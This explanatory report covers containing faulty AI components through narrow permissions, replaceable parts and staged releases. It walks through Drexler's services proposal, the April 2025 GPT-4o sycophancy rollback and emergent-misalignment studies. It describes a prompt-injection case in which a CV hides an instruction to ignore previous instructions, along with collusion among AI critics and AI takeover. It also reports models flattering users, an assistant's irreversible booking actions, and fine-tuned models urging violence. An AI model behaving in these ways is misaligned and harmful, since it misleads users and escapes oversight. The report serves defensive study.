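# Limiting the damage from faulty AI components: narrow permissions, replaceable parts and staged releases

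## What limits the damage from a faulty AI component

Most AI products consist of several components, each with its own task and its own interface to the rest. A shop's customer service chatbot may combine a language model, which generates the text, with a filter that blocks abusive messages, a search tool, a connection to the order database and ordinary code that joins them. Any of these components can go wrong. A new version of the model may behave worse than the old one, the database connection may return the wrong customer's records, or an attacker may take control of one component and use it against the others.

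Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that a fault or compromise in one component can affect before something outside that component stops it. The blast radius is small for a broken spelling checker but large for a model that serves every customer and has the password to the payment system, even if that model rarely fails.

Developers can build an AI system around one general model with wide access, but replacing that model changes every use of it at once. They can also build the system from separate components that each have few permissions. An operator can then replace components one at a time, and new versions reach users in stages. This takes more work, because someone has to define the interfaces, maintain the permission rules and wait between stages. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much damage it prevents. Computer security researchers were studying a version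 of this question long before language models existed.

### Least privilege and privilege separation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers shared by many people. They acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so designers should aim for fewer and less serious ones. One of the principles, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege, or permission, is a right to do something, such as reading a file or approving a payment. Their main argument for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation when a privilege is misused, because fewer programs could have misused it.

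Two of their other principles apply to AI systems. They advised designers to start from no access and add permissions, rather than start from full access and add prohibitions. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and draws a complaint, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions leaves a way in that nobody notices. They also advised minimizing the machinery that all users depend on, because users who have their own copy of a function can escape a mistake in it by switching to another. A single AI model that serves every customer and every task is an example of such shared machinery.

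Privilege separation applies least privilege inside a single program by splitting it into parts with different permissions. The standard example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to another computer over a network. Its server has to accept data from strangers, but it also needs full control of the machine for a few operations, such as checking passwords. In the older design, the same process did both, so a bug in the code that handled network data could let a stranger take full control of the machine.

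In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the server into two processes. One handles all the network traffic and has no special privileges. The other, a small process called the monitor, keeps the privileges and waits for requests. The unprivileged process cannot open the password database, so it sends the monitor a name and password and receives only the result. It cannot read the server's secret key either, but it can ask the monitor for a signature made with that key. The monitor accepts a short list of requests, in a fixed order, and shuts down if it receives anything else.

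After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without privileges, counting the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses. Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra privileges, though this figure is rough because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. They also reviewed security flaws that other people had already found in OpenSSH and concluded that the split would have contained them. One of those flaws was in an outside compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. The split required changing about 2% of the existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it caused no noticeable loss of speed.

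Even with this split, an attacker who controls the unprivileged process can send malformed requests to the monitor, so the interface between them needs the most careful checking. OpenSSH's developers are still working on the split more than twenty years later. *Release 10.0* moved the login code into a separate program with its own memory, and *Release 10.4* tightened the checks on data passed between the separated processes. The split also doesn't contain errors in the privileged part. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a 2024 flaw there that let an attacker take full control of many Linux machines without logging in.

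### What an AI agent can reach

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to choose actions and other software to carry them out. An agent usually consists of the model, tools, outside data sources, a memory and planning routines, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States wrote together. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a task.

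An agent's permissions consist of:

- credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity
- tools, meaning the functions it can call, such as sending an email or issuing a refund
- network routes, meaning the other machines it can connect to
- readable data, because an agent can leak anything it can read.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds an easily missed item: other services that will act on the agent's behalf. An agent with no right to delete a backup may still be able to delete it by taking on an administrator's role or finding an administrator's stored password.

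Developers often write limits such as "never delete customer records" into the prompt, the text that instructs the model. Such a line can make a deletion less likely, but as Jarmak points out, it removes nothing from the list above, because the same process still holds the same credentials and can reach the same tools. If the database rejects deletions from that agent, it does so whatever text the model produces. Narrow permissions are likewise enforced outside the model, and they allow access only to what the current task needs.

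The six agencies illustrate the difference with an imaginary agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious employee tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If it could write only to the folders that patches change, it would not be able to clean up the logs.

Limits outside the model matter most against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads so that the model will follow them. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The system may then treat the line as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares this with the "confused deputy", an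 older kind of flaw in which an attacker with few rights tricks a program with many rights into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers should work on reducing the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a complete fix. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the centre wants fixed, rule-based limits on what a model can do, and wants the model to have no more privileges than the people or systems it deals with.

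Agents also cause damage without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a small case that ABC News reported that August. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The gym's booking system evidently accepted both changes.

Guidance on agents now routinely recommends least privilege. The six agencies say strict adherence to it is critical and tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* warns against the "everything agent", which has many tools and loosely defined duties. It recommends narrow agents whose permissions start at zero and expire when the task ends. Despite this agreement, the evidence for such advice is limited. For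 the containment practices that Jarmak recommends for coding agents, the review found incident reports and accounts from single organisations, but no controlled comparison.

### Staged rollout, restricted release and rollback

Permissions limit what a faulty component can do. Release practices limit how many people it can do it to, and for how long.

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to a growing share of users or traffic and decides at each step whether to continue or stop. If the new version has a fault that shows up in ordinary use, the developer may notice it while most people are still on the old version.

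A restricted release gives a model first to users or organisations that the developer picks for who they are, such as security teams or partners who have signed an agreement. The aim may be to keep a powerful capability away from people who would misuse it, and the restriction can last indefinitely. A restricted release is easy to confuse with a staged release because both begin with a small group. But hand-picked experts are a poor sample of the public, so a month without problems among them gives little evidence of what will happen when millions of people use the model for homework, medical worries and disputes with landlords.

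Rollback means returning to the previous version after someone finds a fault. It stops further harm from the faulty version but does not recover money already paid out or data already leaked.

An organisation that merely uses agents can also widen what it lets them do a little at a time. The six agencies recommend this in their guidance, as one of them, the American signals intelligence agency, noted when announcing it (NSA, 2026).

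### An illustrative model of expected damage

A simple formula shows how these measures fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

**Expected damage = chance of a fault × share of users or resources exposed × harm the component can do per hour × hours until it is stopped**

"Harm per hour" here means the harm when everyone is exposed. Each measure works mainly on one factor:

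| Factor | What reduces it | Where the help runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | Better training and testing; none of the three measures directly | Some faults always get through |
| Share exposed | Staged rollout | Faults that were there before the new version, or that show up late |
| Harm per hour | Narrow permissions | Access that the task really needs |
| Hours until stopped | Replaceable components | Time spent before anyone notices the fault |

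Narrow permissions can also reduce the share exposed, if that share is measured in resources instead of users. An agent that can open one customer's file at a time exposes less than one that can open them all.

Suppose a company's AI system sorts incoming messages, looks up accounts, issues refunds and changes bookings. Each of these four jobs has a 1% chance of a fault in any month, and a fault exposes every user and takes ten hours to stop. The company can give each job to a separate component with access for that job only, or give all four to one assistant.

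| Component | Harm per hour | Chance of a fault per month | Cost of one fault | Expected damage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message sorter | $500 | 1% | $5,000 | $50 |
| Account lookup | $2,500 | 1% | $25,000 | $250 |
| Refunds | $5,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Bookings | $2,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $200 |
| **Four components together** | | about 4% that at least one fails | at most $50,000 for a single fault | **$1,000** |
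| **One wide-access assistant** | $10,000 | about 4% | $100,000 | **$4,000** |

Faults are equally frequent in both designs. The single assistant's expected damage is four times as high because a fault in any job can affect everything the assistant has access to, so a misread message can lead to a refund. This result depends on the guess that each job adds its own 1% chance of failure. If the single assistant failed only 1% of the time in total, perhaps because the company could spend its whole testing budget on one system, its expected damage would also be $1,000. Its worst fault would still cost twice as much as the worst fault in any of the four components.

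Staging and rollback also limit the damage from the single assistant. Suppose a fault arrives with a new version and shows up while only 10% of users have it. The assistant's expected damage falls from $4,000 to $400. If noticing the fault takes six of the ten hours and repairing it takes four, an instant rollback removes the four-hour wait for a repair and reduces the damage to $240. The expected damage from four narrow components is $1,000 if the company releases them to everybody at once and repairs them slowly, and $60 with the same staging and rollback. So for faults that arrive with a new version, a company can get a good deal of protection without dividing its system.

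Staged releases and rollback help less against prompt injection. An attacker can use it against a version that everyone has been running for a year, so there is no small first group to limit the exposure, and the previous version may well have the same weakness. Narrow permissions are the main protection in that case. They also matter more when the harm is immediate. In the formula, harm builds up hour by hour, but a component with permission to delete data can do its worst damage in seconds, before any rollback.

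Replacing one component is also an easier decision than replacing everything. The company with the single assistant may hesitate to undo a bad change in refunds, because it would also have to withdraw any improvements in the other three jobs. Microsoft similarly says that each agent should have its own identity, because operators will not revoke access when doing so affects many agents.

### Two assumptions behind the example

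The $1,000 figure holds only if a fault stays inside the component where it began. But components exchange data, and with language models one component's output is often the next one's instructions. If planted text in a customer's message hijacks the message sorter, the sorter can pass on a false refund request that the refund component carries out. This raises the harm the sorter can do from $500 to $5,500 per hour, and its expected damage from $50 to $550 a month, even though its permissions haven't changed. If every component could misdirect all the others in this way, each fault would again cost $100,000 and the total would return to $4,000.

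The six agencies describe a scenario of this kind, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. This broad access increases the harm done per hour, and because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity, the logs look normal and the attack also takes longer to detect.

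The example also assumes that components fail independently. Four components that run on the same underlying model, or on models with much the same training data, may all fail on the same inputs, which is called correlated failure. The expected damage is still $1,000, because averages add up the same way whether or not the failures coincide. But a month in which all four components fail, which costs $100,000, becomes much more likely. The chance of such a month is one in 100 million if the failures are independent, and one in 100 if the components always fail together. Replacement also becomes less reliable, since a spare component built on the same model may have the same fault.

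## Drexler's proposal to build many bounded services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed limiting what each component is for, whereas least privilege limits what it can reach. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could come to exceed human ability at every task without anyone building a single agent that does them all. It is the fullest early case for building advanced AI from separate parts.

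Much writing on AI risk had instead pictured an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that pursues goals in the world and rewrites its own design until nobody can control it. Drexler called this an AGI agent and thought the picture was modelled too closely on people, whose intelligence happens to come in minds with lasting goals. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, describes this rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of Drexler's thinking.

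Drexler's alternative is built from services. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that performs a particular task, with limits on what it produces, what resources it uses and how long it runs. For example, a superb machine translation system needs to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, but it only takes in text, returns a translation and stops.

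Any fixed set of services would lack one for some new task. Drexler argues that developing a service is itself a task that other services can do. These development services work out what the user wants, design and train a system, test it, release it and revise it after use. With them, the collection could take on any task, and Drexler calls it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). AI could still speed up its own progress, because better development services would produce better components, including components for new development services. But the system making the improvements stays separate from the one it produces, and no system has to modify itself.

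Drexler used engineering design as an example. One component discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. None of them has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. An AGI agent would need the same steps, but they would be hidden inside it. Drexler expected real design systems to use even more specialized parts, and he gave fault isolation as one reason to keep them separate.

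### What separate components let developers do

Even the developers of a neural network usually cannot tell how it arrives at its output. Drexler assumed this might continue, and looked for controls that work on a component's inputs and outputs.

Bounded services are easier to test than a single agent. Developers can test a vision component alone, test it again inside several larger systems, and reuse the version that has proved reliable. In an AGI agent, the same ability is mixed with the agent's goals, so a good test result could mean that the agent is good at the task or that it is behaving well because passing the test serves some other goal. If the agent also modifies itself, it will soon differ from the system that passed the test.

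Developers can also limit the information each component receives. A component cannot leak a customer's address that it never received, and Drexler points out that this holds however the components encode their messages to one another. He applies the same reasoning to training, noting that nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Developers can separately control a service's memory by stopping it from learning once training ends, wiping what it picks up during each task, or rolling it back to an earlier saved copy.

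Limits on computing time and model size work less directly. If developers train a component for one task and penalize the resources it uses, training should remove abilities that the task doesn't need. Training a component alongside a good outside tool should also keep it from developing the tool's ability internally. Each use of that ability then requires a call to the tool, so a monitor could notice a food production system calling the tool for help with making neurotoxins.

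Separate components also let developers keep spares, ask several systems for competing proposals, and have other systems criticize the results. These checks require the systems to be independent. Critics that share the proposer's history and objectives might collude with it, so Drexler recommended using many diverse systems that judge single cases without remembering earlier ones. Copies of an AGI agent would be a poor check on each other, since theorists expected their shared knowledge and goals to make them effectively equivalent. Experiments are needed to determine whether services built on similar language models are independent enough.

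These controls go further than the narrow permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because Drexler also wanted to limit what a component knows and is able to do. Suppose a company's message sorter is a small classifier that can only attach one of five labels. An attacker who fools it can send a message to the wrong queue, but the classifier cannot write a refund request.

### The limits Drexler acknowledged

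Drexler did not claim that the design guaranteed safety. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Excellent development services would also make a dangerous agent easier to build, since someone could order one from them. He thought somebody would probably build an AGI unless others actively prevented it, and he hoped that security and monitoring services would by then be good enough to contain it.

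Drexler's most important concession about containing faults is that bounded services can interact and together behave like an agent that nobody designed. He expected unintended interactions to be routine, and noted that evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems. He called for research into the conditions that prevent this, but gave no test for recognizing a safe combination.

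Drexler was hopeful because developers would often meet such failures in ordinary systems and learn to avoid the designs that cause them. They would get no such practice before a sudden encounter with a self-modifying superintelligence. His argument is reasonable for frequent, small faults, but less reassuring for a rare combination that does great damage the first time it occurs.

### Tasks that do not divide cleanly

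The main objection, as Ngo (2019) put it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Richard Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example of work that seemed hard to divide among services. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on a wide background. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the prose. He accepted that an advanced AI might well have modules, but he doubted that people could specify them and understand their interfaces without falling behind systems that learned their own internal structure, which were already doing better. He added that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so it might be more efficient to merge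 services with similar needs.

Drexler argues that developers build AI systems by combining components, not by dividing up a universal mind as this objection assumes. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines speech recognition, vision and planning. He expected components to be divided where little information needs to pass between them. A company's chemists and accountants, for example, can do most of their daily work separately.

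Ngo's point is a stronger objection to dividing thought than to dividing access. A developer can have one service with broad knowledge write a whole essay without giving it access to payroll records. The hard cases are tasks that require both broad knowledge and broad access, such as handling a customer's complaint from the first email to the refund. To divide such a task, a developer has to decide in advance what information each part will pass to the next, and later parts won't have anything that was left out. Experiments on divided agents can measure how much this lost information hurts performance.

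### Competition from integrated systems

Even if a job can be divided among services, they may lose in the market to a single agent. Shah agreed that services would probably come first, because structured systems tend to need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody could build one. He based this on the success of end-to-end training in deep learning, where developers train one network on the whole job, from raw input to final output, instead of designing the steps in between. This method had already won in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be winning in robotics.

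Drexler argued that a wide range of tasks is better handled by specialized components than by a single system. A driving system trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a component that has learned about children in playgrounds could predict what the child will do next. He also thought it implausible that training a single system was the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all human knowledge.

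Language models have made much of that argument outdated. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the report, and later models learned translation, programming and medical question answering from one broad course of training. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. He conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that combining every ability in one system would be too complex. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

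Drexler replied that general models make specialized services easier to produce. Developers can fit a model to a role with further training or a prompt, and the result can be cheaper and more reliable. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of task-focused agents with equal abilities. This shows that services remain practical, but not that buyers will choose them. Someone who wants an agent to make as much money as possible with little supervision has a reason to pay for a more general one, and in his report Drexler himself called money-maximizing agents a particularly difficult problem.

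### Planners and overseers

Some services have to be broad because their task is to coordinate the others. Ngo argued that an overseer service would need wide knowledge of the world and would have to follow a plan through to its end, which makes its task hard to describe as bounded. A present-day counterpart is the orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents. Like the hijacked message sorter, a faulty orchestrator can do damage through the agents that accept its instructions.

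Long-term planning raises a similar problem. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service might run for a limited time and produce only a plan, but the plan could include deceiving people or causing human extinction. A human reader could reject it, but someone in a hurry to build an AGI could remove the reader and feed the plan straight to other machines. Shah replied that the danger would then lie in the plan and not in the service's own goals. He felt this was easier to address, but admitted he could not really say why.

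Drexler's safeguard is to leave strategic decisions to people. He accepted that missile defense and financial trading can move too fast for human approval. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also give people several excellent options to choose from. He suggested optimizing advice for the results it would produce if followed, so that the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client into agreeing.

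Ngo doubted that people would stay in charge, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategy. The company's narrow systems may then merge into one that both decides and acts. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Human approval can stop a bad plan only if the person approving it understands the plan and the company continues to require approval. Drexler expected senior decision makers to insist on their authority, but a system's design cannot ensure that they will.

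### General models in narrow roles

Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, thought the report's main omission was foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this.

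In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critic argued that instead of many bounded services, the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models. The critic said that all copies of ChatGPT had the same memories and largely the same values, and that an upgrade reached every copy. Barnett replied that general models can still do specialized work, as human assistants with general abilities do. He also said that GPT-4 was a bounded service and did not coordinate with its copies to achieve long-term goals.

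Developers have since moved further from Drexler's proposal. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from conversational systems to persistent ones that reason, act, remember and improve themselves. Drexler had wanted developers to be able to keep memory and improvement separate from performing a task.

Drexler's forecast was most clearly wrong about what individual components would be able to do. He expected a translation system to lack skills far from its task, but a general model used for translation can also write programs. Giving a component a narrow task therefore no longer guarantees that it has narrow abilities. If the company's message sorter is a general language model, an attacker may be able to make it write a refund request.

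The company can still limit the sorter at its boundary by giving it one message at a time, erasing its memory after each one, and passing its output through ordinary code that accepts the five labels and rejects everything else. A fault in the sorter would then do as little damage as one in the old classifier, although the model inside the sorter is capable of far more.

Independence is harder to restore from outside. In 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The only difference is that Fable does not respond to prompts on certain subjects, including security and biology. A flaw in the underlying model would be present in both. Similarly, a company that runs its refund agent and its critic on one model cannot count on the critic to catch errors the model tends to make.

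## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with a new version. The company began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who reported that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

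The same model answered questions about homework, computer code and medical symptoms, so replacing it changed ChatGPT's behaviour in all of these uses at once. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI conceded in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default could not suit all of them.

### How useful changes combined into a fault

OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

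In training, the model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

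This can happen even when each change looks harmless on its own. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks about a bad business plan, and training compares a frank answer with a flattering one. Each of three changes adds 0.8 points to the flattering answer's score.

| Changes included | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.0 | Frank |
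| Any one | 10 | 8.8 | Frank |
| Any two | 10 | 9.6 | Frank |
| All three | 10 | 10.4 | Flattering |

Someone who tested each change alone, or even each pair, would find that the model still preferred the frank answer. OpenAI has not published such figures and says only that each change "may have played a part".

Other research suggests that the thumbs signal strengthened a tendency that already existed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of the general problem. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed, and examines what happens when developers train a model to maximize a reward learned from people's preferences. The harder they optimize for that reward, the more the model's answers come from those that score highest on it.

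In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is B". Even models that had only learned to predict text moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor. The habit of abandoning a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model with later training. So a developer cannot cure sycophancy just by removing one reward signal. Experts told Fortune (2025) much the same at the time of the rollback.

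### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The results of its offline evaluations, sets of questions that staff run before any user sees the model, generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

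The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Users seemed to like the new model, but if people enjoy flattery, all of these measures can improve as sycophancy gets worse.

A larger test group would only have measured that preference more precisely. Larger groups help reveal faults that few people encounter, but this fault was common and the test counted it as an improvement. The test also used the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to its training. This was a correlated failure, because an answer that got an undeserved reward in training was likely to get an undeserved good rating in the test.

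The remaining check was a group of experienced staff who talked to the model and judged its behavior. Some felt it was slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against measurements that looked good, and it chose to release the update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this decision the biggest mistake.

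OpenAI has since called the decision wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let personality or reliability problems block a release even when they can't be measured precisely, and to try some updates on volunteers first. Letting impressions block a release will sometimes delay a good update, but that does far less harm than releasing a bad one to every user.

### Changing the prompt before restoring the model

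The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. OpenAI's staff watched the feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, while OpenAI was still restoring it for paying subscribers.

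The prompt was a replaceable component in an otherwise monolithic system, so engineers could change it without changing the model. But the behavior that training had produced remained, and OpenAI had to roll back the update to remove it.

A slower rollout might have limited the damage more than a faster rollback. The new version had reached all users before the weekend when staff recognized the problem. If OpenAI had stopped at 10% of users until Monday, the other 90% would never have encountered the fault. But staff would also have had less evidence of the problem. Some of that evidence came from users who complained and joked about the answers on social media, and a tenth as many users would have produced fewer complaints.

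### Training has no permission boundary

Developers can use permissions to protect a database from an agent, but they have no comparable way to protect one of a model's behaviours while training another. A model's knowledge and behaviour depend on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and many of the same weights contribute to answers about code, medicine and money. Training changes whichever weights will raise the score, even if other behaviours depend on them. Developers can check afterwards whether the model has become less honest.

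In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model, among other things, told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

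*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them. Secretly giving customers unsafe code suggests that a person is untrustworthy in other ways, but a teacher supplying it on request does not.

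To test this explanation, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice in the same fields did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The team then searched the model's internal activity for features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later did the same with four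 open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by adjusting a single feature.

On this account, GPT-4o had already learned to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. Training it on bad advice about cars strengthens an untrustworthy character, because such a character would give that advice, and this character also affects the model's answers on every other subject.

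Developers may be able to build something like a boundary inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking the internal activity associated with the bad character throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Applying the same block to the weight changes barely helped, leaving 26.6%. This protection depends on knowing beforehand which character to block. Other researchers are trying to build models with parts that developers can remove.

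Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can hide the fault. The models in that study were trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding task. Mixing good and bad examples had a similar effect. A GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of them when the prompt asked for answers in the form of code. Restoring the earlier weights is therefore safer than further training, because those weights never contained the fault.

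Misalignment spreads much more easily in some models than in others. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. They scored each change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). The averages ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least, with no clear relationship to model size. The highest score may partly reflect lost ability, since that model also got worse at ordinary tasks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that even minor details, such as the length of the training answers, influence the effect, and questions whether it reflects a stable change in the model.

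All these researchers used deliberately bad examples, whereas OpenAI was trying to improve its model. It reported nothing as extreme as the answers that Betley and colleagues saw. The most relevant of the 13 sets consisted of sycophantic answers. Training on it worsened misbehaviour other than sycophancy by an average of 0.33. A company that finds its model has become too agreeable should therefore check whether it has also become less truthful, or more likely to help with something dangerous.

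### What separate parts would have changed

If the changes of April 2025 had been in separate components, OpenAI could have looked for the cause by replaying the same conversations with one new component at a time. For example, it could have switched off memory and counted the flattering answers again. Because training had merged the changes into one set of weights, an equivalent test required training more versions of the model, each with one of the changes left out. The rollback also removed the fresher data and any other improvements along with the flattery, because no one could remove the thumbs signal's influence and keep the rest.

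Using separate models for different products could also have kept the fault out of some of them. OpenAI now does this to some extent. In August 2026 it updated GPT-5.6 Sol only for everyday conversation. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* states that the version behind Work and its coding agent, Codex, did not change, and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by release month. If the August version had been flattering, it would not have reached programmers who were using the July one.

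Dividing the system into components would not have supplied the missing test. Whichever component wrote the final answers would have set the tone of every conversation, and a flattering one would still have passed the A/B test. Narrow permissions would not have helped either, because the harm came from the model's text, which it needed permission to produce.

Features that look separate in the product may also be linked in training. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward signal had accidentally favoured answers containing such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit then spread to other personalities. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce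 a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially when developers reuse the model's answers as training data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and that it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. As in April 2025, OpenAI used an instruction in the prompt as a stopgap. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but bad medical advice favoured by a reward could spread in the same way.

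Even separate changes can take a long time to diagnose. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a prompt instruction to write shorter answers. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, and Anthropic could undo each change without touching the others.

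| Change | Introduced | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole model | 24 April 2025 | about 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code, deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

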